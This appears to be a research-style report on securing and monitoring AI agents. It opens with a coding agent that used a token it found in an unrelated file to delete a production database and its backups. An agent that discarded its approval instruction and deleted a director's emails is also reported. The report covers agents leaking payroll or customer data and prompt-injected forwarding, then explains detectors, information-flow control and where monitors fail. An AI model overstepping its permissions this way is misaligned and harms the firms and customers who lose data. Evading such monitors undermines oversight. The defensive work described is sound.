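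The agent found the token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

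Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

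Some reports describe the setup in ways that don't fit the two first-hand accounts. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Railway's first-hand account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the agent found a token on the user's machine and decided for itself to delete the volume. The agent did have effective permission to access production, but nobody had meant to give it that permission.

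Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project, and says this token had the broadest scope, partly because the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Both can be largely right. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted a token that could only edit domains, and the workspace and project tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works rather than which operations it allows.

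Reports differ on how much data was recovered, mainly because they date from different times. Crane's post describes three months of missing bookings. The OECD's entry records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, a figure that probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data again. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and Kaya and colleagues attribute it to Railway's own backups. The loss was almost certainly temporary, although the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway.

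### What the logs could have shown, and when

A review of the token before the agent started would have given the earliest warning. It would have shown that the token had authority over the whole account but, if Crane's description is complete, had been used only to change domains. That large permission gap included the power to delete production.

There was also a warning about Railway on the company's forum. On 13 April another customer lost a volume and asked for help in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee explained there that deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard.

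That day, the agent's trace would have contained a failed credential, a search for another, and a read of an unrelated file with a token in it. If a monitoring system had combined that read with a classification of the file as "contains password", it could have paused the agent automatically. Neither account includes the time between the agent finding the token and the deletion, so it is unclear whether a person would have had time to step in.

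Once the agent made the call, no alert could have prevented the loss. An alert can prevent permanent loss only if:

detection delay + time to respond < time during which someone can undo the action

PocketOS had no time in which it could reverse the deletion, so even an alarm raised at the moment of deletion would have been too late. Crane responded in ten minutes, which is fast by any ordinary standard and would have been more than fast enough if the agent had deleted the volume through the dashboard.

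### Making deletions wait

Delaying deletion gives people more time to stop it. After the incident, Railway also applied its 48-hour window to deletions made through its API. When a deletion request arrives, the system schedules the volume for deletion two days later and emails the customer a link to cancel. The data stays in place during those two days.

In Kaya and colleagues' tests with default settings, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. After recovery, the number of trials with lost records fell to zero. On ClickHouse, it fell from 68 to 17 out of 431 trials, because ClickHouse can restore a dropped table but not deleted rows. On MySQL, it stayed at 66. This may somewhat understate how much MySQL can recover, because the researchers had cleared the change log, which might have helped to rebuild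 the data.

They also ran the recovery within seconds of each mistake, and ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes by default. A monitor that checked the log once an hour would detect a deletion made at a random time within eight minutes about 13% of the time. Railway allows two days, but for a deletion on a Friday afternoon that period ends on Sunday afternoon, so somebody has to read the alert at the weekend.

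Delaying deletion has drawbacks. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, saw that a deleted volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed, and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and try a more forceful method. The system should therefore report that the deletion is scheduled, and the agent's credential should not allow it to shorten the wait. Railway's support system told another customer that nobody could shorten it (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). That protects well against a hasty agent, but it can be a problem for a firm that must erase someone's data the same day.

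### Backups the agent can't reach

A backup is useful here only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the backup. PocketOS's volume backups didn't meet this condition, and neither did DataTalks.Club's automatic snapshots. Kaya and colleagues recount that a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database in February 2026. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally, but it is unwise to rely on a provider having a copy that nobody asked for.

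Copies in several locations don't protect data if one deletion can remove them all. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that replication across regions didn't help, and that a backup held by another company saved the data.

A backup stored next to the original may also look like clutter. Agents with full permissions caused permanent data loss in 392 trials, and in 215 of those they destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. In most of those 215 trials, the agents had been asked to remove everything the application didn't use and took the request literally, as a person new to the job might have done.

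Restoring a backup can cause new damage or leave some of the old damage in place. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of reversing an agent's edit after someone else had worked on the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's later work. Kaya and colleagues found that restoring the application's data on MySQL left in place an administrator account that the mistake had created. A firm that restores its payroll data after an incident should also check its user accounts.

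### Asking before an irreversible call

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for read-only calls to R4, which includes anything that discloses content to outsiders. A change belongs in R1 only if the earlier state has been saved in full, the account that made the change can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition even though the data was recovered, because only Railway's staff could retrieve it. In their system, a gate requires approval for calls in R2 and above and treats any call it doesn't recognise as R4.

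The researchers tested the gate on recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run. At that rate, a firm with 200 agent tasks a day would face about 315 requests a day, and people who approve 93% of prompts, as Anthropic's users did, may not read the one for a harmful action. In all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the gate would have stopped it. A simpler rule that asked before every write covered 18 of these attacks. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated web page requests as a possible way to leak data.

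An approval request also has to show what the person is approving. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that a request to approve a typed command doesn't show which files the command will delete. The PocketOS request would have been nearly as unclear, since it contained the word `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits. A tired developer who knew the agent was working in staging might well have approved it. It would have been harder to approve a request worded "Delete the volume that holds the live database and its backups."

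Finally, the rule that requires approval should also exist outside the agent's instructions. The same work describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails. By the director's account, the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history to save space. Prisma, which makes database software, builds the check into its tool, which refuses to run its most destructive commands for an agent until a person consents. This works only if the tool recognises that an agent is calling it. A server that asks for approval of every such deletion doesn't need to identify whether the sender is an agent.

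## Following data as an agent moves it

Suppose contracts-bot can now email suppliers. On Tuesday it reads the payroll spreadsheet at 14:12 and emails a supplier at 14:13. The drive's log shows a permitted read, and the mail server's log shows a permitted email. If the email included the finance director's salary, neither entry would show it, because the figure would have passed through the agent's context, the text that the model works from, which neither system records.

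A person leaking the payroll would probably attach the file, which a mail filter could recognise. But an agent can put a single figure from the file into a sentence about a contract renewal. To follow that figure, the firm needs data lineage, a record of where data came from and where it went, including altered copies.

The easiest approach is to join the logs by run number and list every run in which an agent read something confidential and then sent something out. For contracts-bot, the list would be short and worth reading. But the payslip agent's job is to read payroll and email payslips, so the list would include all of its runs, and a run that sent a payslip to the wrong employee would look like the others. To catch that mistake, a person or a program has to compare what the agent read with what it sent.

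### The ways out

Email is only one route by which an agent can move data. BigID's *AI Agent Data Exfiltration*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools, also lists replies, files, web requests, memory, logs and hand-offs to other agents. Changing sharing settings can expose data too.

| Route | Example with the payroll data | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent mentions a salary in an email to a supplier | Mail server |
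| File | It saves a staff-cost summary in a folder that suppliers can open | Drive |
| Web request | It requests a web address that has an account number in it | Tool gateway or network log |
| Sharing setting | It makes the whole drive public so that a supplier can open one contract | Drive's administrative log |
| Reply | It answers an intern's question about staff costs with individual salaries | Agent's content log |
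| Hand-off | It passes the payroll rows to mail-bot as background for a letter | Both agents' traces |
| Memory | It saves the salaries in its notes and uses them in someone else's session | Memory store, if it logs reads |

Sharing settings are easy to miss because the agent sends nothing. The data leaves later, when an outsider opens the folder.

Some chat programs fetch a preview of every link that appears in a conversation, so any data in the link's address is sent to the linked site as soon as an agent posts the link, even if no one clicks it. Okta, which sells identity software, reports that in July 2025 a researcher found a flaw of this kind in Anthropic's tool server for the chat program Slack, and that Anthropic withdrew the server instead of repairing it.

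### Replies to people with fewer rights

An agent can disclose data just by answering a question. In January 2025 the accounting software company Sage took its assistant, Sage Copilot, offline for several hours. Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records* reports that a source told The Register that a customer had asked for a list of recent invoices and also received data from other customers' accounts. Sage's spokesperson told The Register that the assistant had shown "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers but had exposed no invoices.

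The two accounts disagree about what the assistant disclosed but agree that some customers saw information about other businesses. Nobody had attacked the system, and the problem was discovered because the customer reported it. Neither account gives the cause. If the assistant had permission to read every customer's records, its reads would have looked normal in the log. A better check would have compared the customer number on each record it retrieved with that of the customer asking.

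That check is harder when several people read the same reply. Okta repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's access. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget, and the agent posts a reply that includes executives' salaries. The file system checks whether the officer can read the salaries, but nothing checks whether everyone else in the channel can.

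Okta proposes that the agent retrieve only what every member of the channel may see, which its products help to do. This is sensible, and it stops the agent from ever holding the salaries. But in a large channel, there may be almost no files that everyone is allowed to read. Membership also changes, so someone who joins next week may be able to scroll back to an answer that everyone in the channel was allowed to see when the agent posted it, but that the new member is not.

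### Matching what left with what was there

Data loss prevention tools traditionally recognise sensitive data by its form. An exact match searches outgoing text for a known value, such as the finance director's account number. A fingerprint match hashes many short passages of a protected file and looks for the same hashes in the outgoing text, so it can recognise a copied paragraph without storing the original. A pattern match looks for any text in a given format, such as eight digits in a row.

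Suppose the payroll contains the line "Finance director, salary 96,000, account 40718835", and the firm has set up all three kinds of match.

| What the agent sends | Exact match on the account number | Fingerprint of the line | Pattern of eight digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line, copied | Found | Found | Found |
| The line in French, with the same account number | Found | Missed | Found |
| "Account 4071 8835" | Missed | Missed | Found only if the pattern allows spaces |
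| "Your finance director earns just under 100,000" | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A language model is most likely to write the last message, because people often use it to summarise and rephrase. That message omits the exact salary and the account number but still reveals roughly what the director earns.

Loosening the match causes false alarms. The eight-digit pattern would also flag a supplier's account number in an ordinary email about an invoice. A rule that flagged every mention of the finance director near a number would catch the summary, but also every email that gives the director's phone extension.

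### Labels that travel with the data

Software can keep track of data from the moment the agent reads it, instead of trying to recognise it on its way out. A step where data enters the agent, such as reading the payroll, is called a source. A step where data can leave or have an effect, such as sending an email, is called a sink.

Programmers have long used this approach, called taint tracking, on ordinary software. A tracker marks a value when it enters the program and copies the mark whenever the program copies the value. But a language model doesn't copy values in any way a tracker can follow, so the cautious choice is to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read.

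Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on that assumption. Every piece of data has two labels. Its confidentiality label lists who may read it, and its integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels:

- Only people who could read every source may read the result.
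- If any source is untrusted, so is the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about putting this into practice, gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't entitled to them yet. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes is:

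{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The symbol ∩ means "the people in both sets". Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him its reply without a person's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, he would be in both sets and the agent could reply to him without approval.

The label depends on what the agent read, not on how it worded the reply, so paraphrasing doesn't remove it. The drawback is that the label also covers replies that disclose no sensitive data. A reply telling Marco only that Alex was free for lunch would still need approval.

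FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two rules for this check. The first permits an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The second permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a planted instruction from taking over the agent, but it would limit what the agent could then leak.

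The first rule would make contracts-bot useless if applied strictly. Suppliers write the contracts, so the contracts are untrusted, and the agent could no longer send an email after reading one. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model and giving it only a name that stands for the text. A separate model with no tools reads the text and answers a narrow question, such as whether the contract expires this quarter. FIDES can restrict that answer to yes or no. A malicious instruction in the contract might change the answer, but it couldn't tell the main model to copy the salaries, so the firm could reasonably let the main model act on the answer.

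Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and prompt injections. It stopped every attack in the set when suitable rules were enforced, but some attacks succeeded when the rules were off, as they did against the other designs tested. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1, mainly because hiding text left more actions available to it.

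FIDES doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent looks up a salary and, depending on the amount, opens either the standard or the executive pension form. Someone who can see which form it opened learns something about the salary, even though no salary data reached the form. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would prevent this, but it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

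Microsoft's sample rule for its chat program Teams also leaves a gap for honest mistakes. It lets the agent post a message, whoever is in the channel, if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The reasoning is that without untrusted text, the user must have wanted the message sent. That is fair protection against attackers, but if the office manager asked contracts-bot for a note on staffing and it misjudged how much payroll detail to include, the rule would let the note through to the whole channel.

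In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) notes that the framework records labels and decisions for each call, which gives an investigator some of the lineage that ordinary logs lack. It also acknowledges that the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the firm's developers forgot to label the drive, the payroll would pass every check, and the log would record it as public data. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would generate many more approval requests.

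### Reconstructing the path afterwards

Most agents run without labels, so an investigator has to work out from the logs where the data went. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that does this by looking for paths from sources to sinks in the record of a run. That record includes the user's request, the tool calls and their results, memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning.

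NeuroTaint starts with a default list of which tools are sources and which are sinks. A firm can add to the list, for instance by naming the payroll folder as a source. NeuroTaint then builds a provenance graph, in which each point is a tool call and each line shows data passing from one call to a later one. For Tuesday's run, a line would lead from `read_file` on the payroll towards the email.

That line shows only that the salary could have reached the email. To find out whether it did, NeuroTaint compares the text from the source with the text at the sink, using up to four tests and starting with the one that needs the least computation.

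| Test | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Adds a unique code to the source's text and searches for that code at the sink | The model drops the code, or NeuroTaint can't alter the source's text |
| Shared wording | Finds the longest sequence the two texts have in common and flags it at 15% of the shorter text | The model rewrites everything |
| Similar meaning | Scores how alike the texts are in meaning and flags 0.60 or more | The relevant passage is a small part of a long document |
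| Similar meaning, by passage | Splits the source into passages and scores each one | Repeated rewriting weakens the resemblance |

The tests of meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and a score of 1 means the directions are the same. "Your finance director earns just under 100,000" should score fairly high against the payroll line, though the two have few words in common.

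A source may have caused an action even if the text shows no connection between them. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an email posing as a policy update leads an agent to forward a customer's message to an outsider. The forwarded message contains nothing from that email. NeuroTaint therefore replaces the email with a neutral placeholder and tests whether the agent would still have forwarded the message. If not, it reports that the email influenced the action.

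This is the right question, but NeuroTaint answers it with a language model's prediction instead of rerunning the agent. The model receives both versions of the history and also estimates its confidence in the prediction. NeuroTaint removes only one source at a time, so if two web pages contained the same instruction, removing either would leave the other in place, and the test could miss the influence of both.

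Finally, NeuroTaint keeps its labels from one session to the next. In another example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory and uses the figure in a report three days later. The second session's log shows only that the agent read its own notes, but NeuroTaint stored the original label with the note, so it can trace the figure back to the forecast.

### How well NeuroTaint did

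Tests of this kind are scarce. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions. Cai and colleagues built their own, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks. Data from the source was meant to reach or influence the sink in only half of the 400 scenarios, though runs in the other half might still contain both the source and the sink. They ran each scenario five times, took the majority verdict, and tested FIDES the same way.

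| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, which is high only if both are. Flipping a coin for each scenario would score about 0.5 on all three measures, so FIDES did barely better than chance.

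That result is harsh on FIDES, which was built for a different purpose. FIDES treats data as possibly having reached the sink whenever a path exists, which is a good reason to ask for approval but poor evidence of a leak. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like trouble connecting it to them than a weakness of labels, but leaving those four out would raise its F1 only to about 0.58. NeuroTaint's lead was largest where data crossed between sessions or agents. It found 28 of those 30 connections, and FIDES found five.

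The tools scored almost the same on two test sets that other researchers built. Both scored above 0.99 on InjecAgent and 0.76 on part of ToolEmu. Those tests measure whether the agent did something unsafe, not whether data flowed, so they don't refute the TaintBench result. But TaintBench's categories closely follow the kinds of evidence that NeuroTaint looks for, and its designers would naturally have thought of cases their own tool could handle.

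A firm should expect a much higher rate of false alarms than TaintBench's one in 12. Fourteen of the harmless scenarios tested whether the detector could tell a real connection from text that merely shared a topic with the source. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14, and FIDES flagged nine. These scenarios made up only 7% of the harmless ones, but in an office nearly everything an agent writes is on the same topic as something it has read. Contracts-bot, for example, both reads and writes about renewals.

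Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and judged which actions were unsafe. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real connections, but its instructions told it to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data, a hint it wouldn't have in an office.

The main results came from agents running a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models often refuse a suspicious action before the data reaches the sink. A scenario counted as a real connection even if the agent refused, so the recall figure reflects both leaks that NeuroTaint missed and leaks that never happened.

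NeuroTaint analyzes a run after it ends, so it can explain an email the agent sent but can't block it. The audit is quick, taking about a quarter of a second for each unit of the run. A bigger obstacle is that its input includes the model's reasoning, which some recorders deliberately leave out, and the full text of every tool result. A firm that logs only metadata couldn't use it.

### Data that nobody asked the agent to send

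Even a perfect tracker would show only that data moved, and often the user wanted it to. If the office manager asks contracts-bot to send a supplier its renewal date, the agent should send the date without attaching the whole contracts register, which includes every other supplier's prices.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it with four sets:

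over-exposed = (sent − (intended ∪ necessary)) ∩ retrieved

The symbol ∪ means "in either set", and the minus sign removes those items. In the main example, a user asks an agent to take the date and amount of the latest payment from a file and email them to an auditor. The file also contains the card number and security code, and the agent sends everything.

- Retrieved: date, amount, card number, security code.
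- Sent: the same four, plus the auditor's address.
- Intended: date, amount.
- Necessary: the auditor's address, because an email needs one.
- Over-exposed: card number, security code.

Lin and colleagues also describe a user asking the email assistant Shortwave to pass on a workspace identifier from a setup email. Shortwave included access tokens from the same email, which the recipient could have used to get into the workspace's systems.

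AgentRaft searches for such cases before anyone deploys the agent. To work out which tools can pass data to which others, it compares the types of data they accept and return, then uses a language model to check whether each connection makes sense. It then lists every chain of tools from a source to a sink. For each chain, it writes requests for only some of the fields in a file, runs the agent, and checks which other fields reach the sink. Three language models then vote on whether the task needed those other fields, guided by the principles of European, Californian and Chinese privacy law.

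Lin and colleagues collected the 6,675 tools in their paper's headline figure from an online directory, but they ran the tests on four agents of their own, with 121 functions between them, simulated data and the model GPT-5.1. Of 608 chains, 347 (57%) produced over-exposure in at least one of five attempts. Over-exposure occurred in 38% of individual requests, which is a better guide to how often a user would meet the problem. The paper also reports that 65% of transmitted fields were over-exposed, but that figure covers only the requests where something had already gone wrong.

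The figures probably overstate how much data reached other people. Lin and colleagues describe a sink as a function that sends data to third parties, but their list includes creating a note, writing a file and adding a browser bookmark. The data analysis agent had seven sinks, all of which wrote to files, folders, charts or databases. Copying a card number into the user's own spreadsheet is careless, but it discloses the number only if someone else can open the spreadsheet.

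The three-model vote had a precision of 97% and a recall of 98% when compared with manual checks. Single models did much worse, with an F1 of about 84%. The manual checks covered only requests where AgentRaft had found over-exposure, so they don't measure how often it would wrongly flag an agent that had sent only what the user asked for.

A firm could apply the same definition to its logs. It would need the text the agent sent and a clear idea of what the user wanted, which in practice means the original request. Deciding what was necessary is the hard part. If the office manager asks contracts-bot to "tell the supplier about the renewal", reasonable people could disagree about whether the email should include the new price.

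An agent can also over-expose data in a way that AgentRaft's test would miss. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, which relies on the security company NordLayer, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes. The assistant needed one access token from a settings file but read the whole file, which also held live passwords and a token for the personnel system. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside AI service that ran the model.

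The passwords left the company when the assistant read them, because an agent that uses an outside model sends that model whatever its tools return. AgentRaft would miss this disclosure, since it counts data as sent only when it reaches a sink tool, and none was involved here. One remedy that Lin and colleagues suggest, replacing tools that return whole records with narrower ones, would still help. A tool that fetched only the required token would have kept the other passwords out of the model's context.

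## Telling misuse from ordinary activity

A firm whose agents run thousands of sessions a week can't follow the data through every one. (A session is a single run of an agent on a task.) It needs a detector, a program that picks out the sessions a person should look at. There are three kinds:

- A fixed rule raises an alert when a session meets a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as exporting more than 1,000 customer records.
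- A statistical baseline describes an agent's normal activity, usually from past logs, and raises an alert when new activity differs too much from it.
- A sequence model judges whether the agent's actions fit together and fit the task. It can be a program that has learned the usual order of tool calls, or a language model that reads the session as a reviewer would.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces baselines back to the Anderson report of 1980. That report proposed looking for use outside normal hours and for abnormal frequency, volume and patterns of access. This list still describes most baselines fairly well.

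### One export, three detectors

Suppose the forty-person firm adds support-bot, an agent that answers customers' questions and can read the table of 4,200 customers. A customer writes to ask why the firm charged her twice. Support-bot looks up her record, exports the whole table and attaches it to its reply. Her message may have contained a planted instruction, or the agent may have mistaken the table for a list of her payments.

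The rule raises an alert because 4,200 records is more than 1,000. It needs no history, so it would have raised the same alert on support-bot's first day, and anyone reading the alert can see at once why it fired.

The baseline compares the session with support-bot's past. Suppose the agent looks up two customers in an average session, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) of 1.5. A common test divides the difference from the average by the standard deviation:

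(4,200 − 2) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2,800

If the firm sets the alarm at 3, this activity would clearly raise an alert. But so would a session in which support-bot looked up seven members of one family.

Here, the sequence model is a language model that reviews the customer's message and the list of tool calls. Answering a question about one person's payments doesn't require everyone's records, so the model raises an alert and gives that as the reason.

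All three detectors catch this export, but their verdicts differ on similar sessions.

| Session | Rule | Baseline | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks about a double charge, and the agent exports 4,200 records | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| The office manager asks for the same export to announce a price change | False alarm | False alarm | Probably no alert |
| The agent looks up three unrelated customers in each of 1,400 sessions | Missed | Missed | Alert only if it checks every lookup against the customer's message |

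*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared all three kinds of detector on ordinary computer logs, not on agents. Of 51 anomalous scenarios, the rule-based tool Wazuh caught 16, a statistical detector from OpenSearch caught 13, and the best of three language models caught 45. That model also raised false alarms on two of the 24 normal scenarios, compared with one for Wazuh and none for OpenSearch. Its false alarm rate of 8.3% would be too high for a firm with thousands of sessions a week.

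### Baselines learned from people

Much of the monitoring that security teams built for human insiders also works for AI agents. An agent's log entries have the same basic fields as a person's, so the same software can count records, detect a first visit to a folder and compare one account with others in the same role.

Some signals stop being useful when the activity comes from an agent, though. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives the example of an authorised action that becomes suspicious because it happens at 03:00 and goes to an external server. The external server still matters when an agent does this, but the time doesn't, because 03:00 is a sensible time for a scheduled job.

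Baselines of normal behaviour were hard to maintain even when the users were people. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), each user's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep retuning the models, and both rules and learned models still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. Agents make these problems worse in several ways.

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly when a developer edits its instructions or the provider releases a new version of the model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a firm's usual change control would not catch the provider's release, even though it can invalidate the baseline. The monitor may then raise false alarms or, worse, give unwarranted assurance. Many firms would need several baselines at once. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, who work for Datadog, a seller of monitoring tools, report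 in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models.

Sessions are often short, which gives a detector little evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a detector with memory of earlier steps to one that uses only the latest change. The detector with memory scored 0.40 higher on a 0-to-1 scale when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only 0.09 higher when three or fewer did. The study tested faults rather than misuse, but a detector would face the same difficulty with a support agent that leaks a table in its fourth and final step.

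Agents also run in parallel. If fifty copies of support-bot start on a busy morning, the account's total hourly activity jumps even though each copy is behaving normally. If contracts-bot shares its account with the payslip agent, the baseline combines their activity, so payroll reads look routine for either agent.

A firm can at least measure how much an update changes. *RADE* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of requests and running them through the old and new versions of the whole system. The drift is:

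D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If support-bot's new version produces a different outcome for 12 of 200 saved requests, D is 6%, and someone should read those 12, since the change may be an improvement. D also misses changes in the content of an answer, so a version that started quoting other customers' addresses could still score zero.

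*Recursive Governance* proposes suspending the agent whenever the model version changes, until the firm has built a new baseline. This is safe, but a support desk might lose its agent for days. If the provider keeps the old version available, the firm can build the new baseline from saved requests before it switches.

Drift and misuse can look alike in a log, so a detector needs a way to tell them apart. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors tool servers for changes in behaviour, instructs its reviewing model not to treat change alone as malicious and to give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

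### Whether narrow agents are more regular than people

Arguably, an agent with a narrow job should be easier to model than a person. An AI agent that handles customer support has a few tools and the same instructions every day, while an employee in that job also files expenses, covers for colleagues and might look up a celebrity's account out of curiosity.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that when a model repeats a task, the order in which it calls tools varies far less than the arguments it passes to them. If so, a baseline for normal tool order could be very narrow. But misuse is likely to show in the arguments, which include the file name and the recipient, and these would vary more even in ordinary activity.

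In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to ordinary programs. The program `cat` typically reads files and the web server `nginx` handles network traffic, so each should have its own profile. They blame many false alarms on detectors that put such different programs into one broad class. A firm would make the equivalent mistake if it used a single baseline for "AI agents".

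The best opposing evidence comes from Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. Zavrak trained detectors on recorded agent sessions covering 80 tasks and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

| What the detector saw | Tasks it had met in training | New tasks |
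|---|---|---|
| Metadata: tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content: the meaning of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The detector that used only metadata had mostly memorised which tools went with which task, and it did little better than guessing when the task changed. Adding content helped a great deal. A simpler type of classifier that used content reached 0.975 on new tasks, but this approach requires logging the content.

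The content scores may be too high because the attacked sessions all targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal sessions came from eight. A detector could have scored higher by recognising glm-4-flash.

Both sides can be right about different agents. Contracts-bot does one job every quarter, so its work is more like the tasks a detector was trained on. The work of an office assistant that takes requests from forty people is closer to the new tasks, and a baseline of its tool calls probably won't be very useful.

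### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built and tested *TraceAegis*, the fullest attempt to exploit the regular behavior of narrow agents. It uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, all of which a tool gateway can record. One of their test agents directs patients to the right clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, looks up which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department.

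TraceAegis learns what is normal from past traces in three steps:

1. It gives every tool a level. The keyword tool comes first, so it gets level 1, and the recommendation tool gets level 2. Some traces visit orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so TraceAegis concludes that their order doesn't matter and puts both at level 3.
2. It splits each trace into units that pass through the levels once. A visit to two departments becomes two units: keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics; and keywords, recommendation, psychiatry.
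3. A language model summarises the units of each type into a rule with conditions. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule is "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

It then checks each new trace twice. The structural check tests whether the units have occurred before. For example, a trace fails if the agent fetched a department's checklist before it looked up any symptoms. If a trace passes, a language model performs the semantic check by comparing the trace's content with the rule's conditions. A trace in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat would fail this second check, even though the agent used the tools in a normal order.

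Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as directing a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

The paper's headline F1 scores are 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement, but its detailed results reverse them. With DeepSeek-V3, the model that did best on healthcare, F1 was 0.965 for healthcare and 0.932 for procurement. Either way, the model did better with TraceAegis than without it, when it scored 0.850 and 0.842.

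Most of the gain came from splitting traces into units. Without that step, the clinic score with DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.756. The choice of language model also mattered, mainly for the semantic check. On procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model tested. Of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with the smaller Gemma 3.

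The published precision and accuracy figures imply that each test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, with false alarms on about 10 of the normal clinic traces (3%) and 21 of the normal procurement traces (7%). Those traces came from agents with a set workflow. If a real clinic opened a new department, every patient the agent sent there would produce an unfamiliar unit and trigger a false alarm until someone updated the model.

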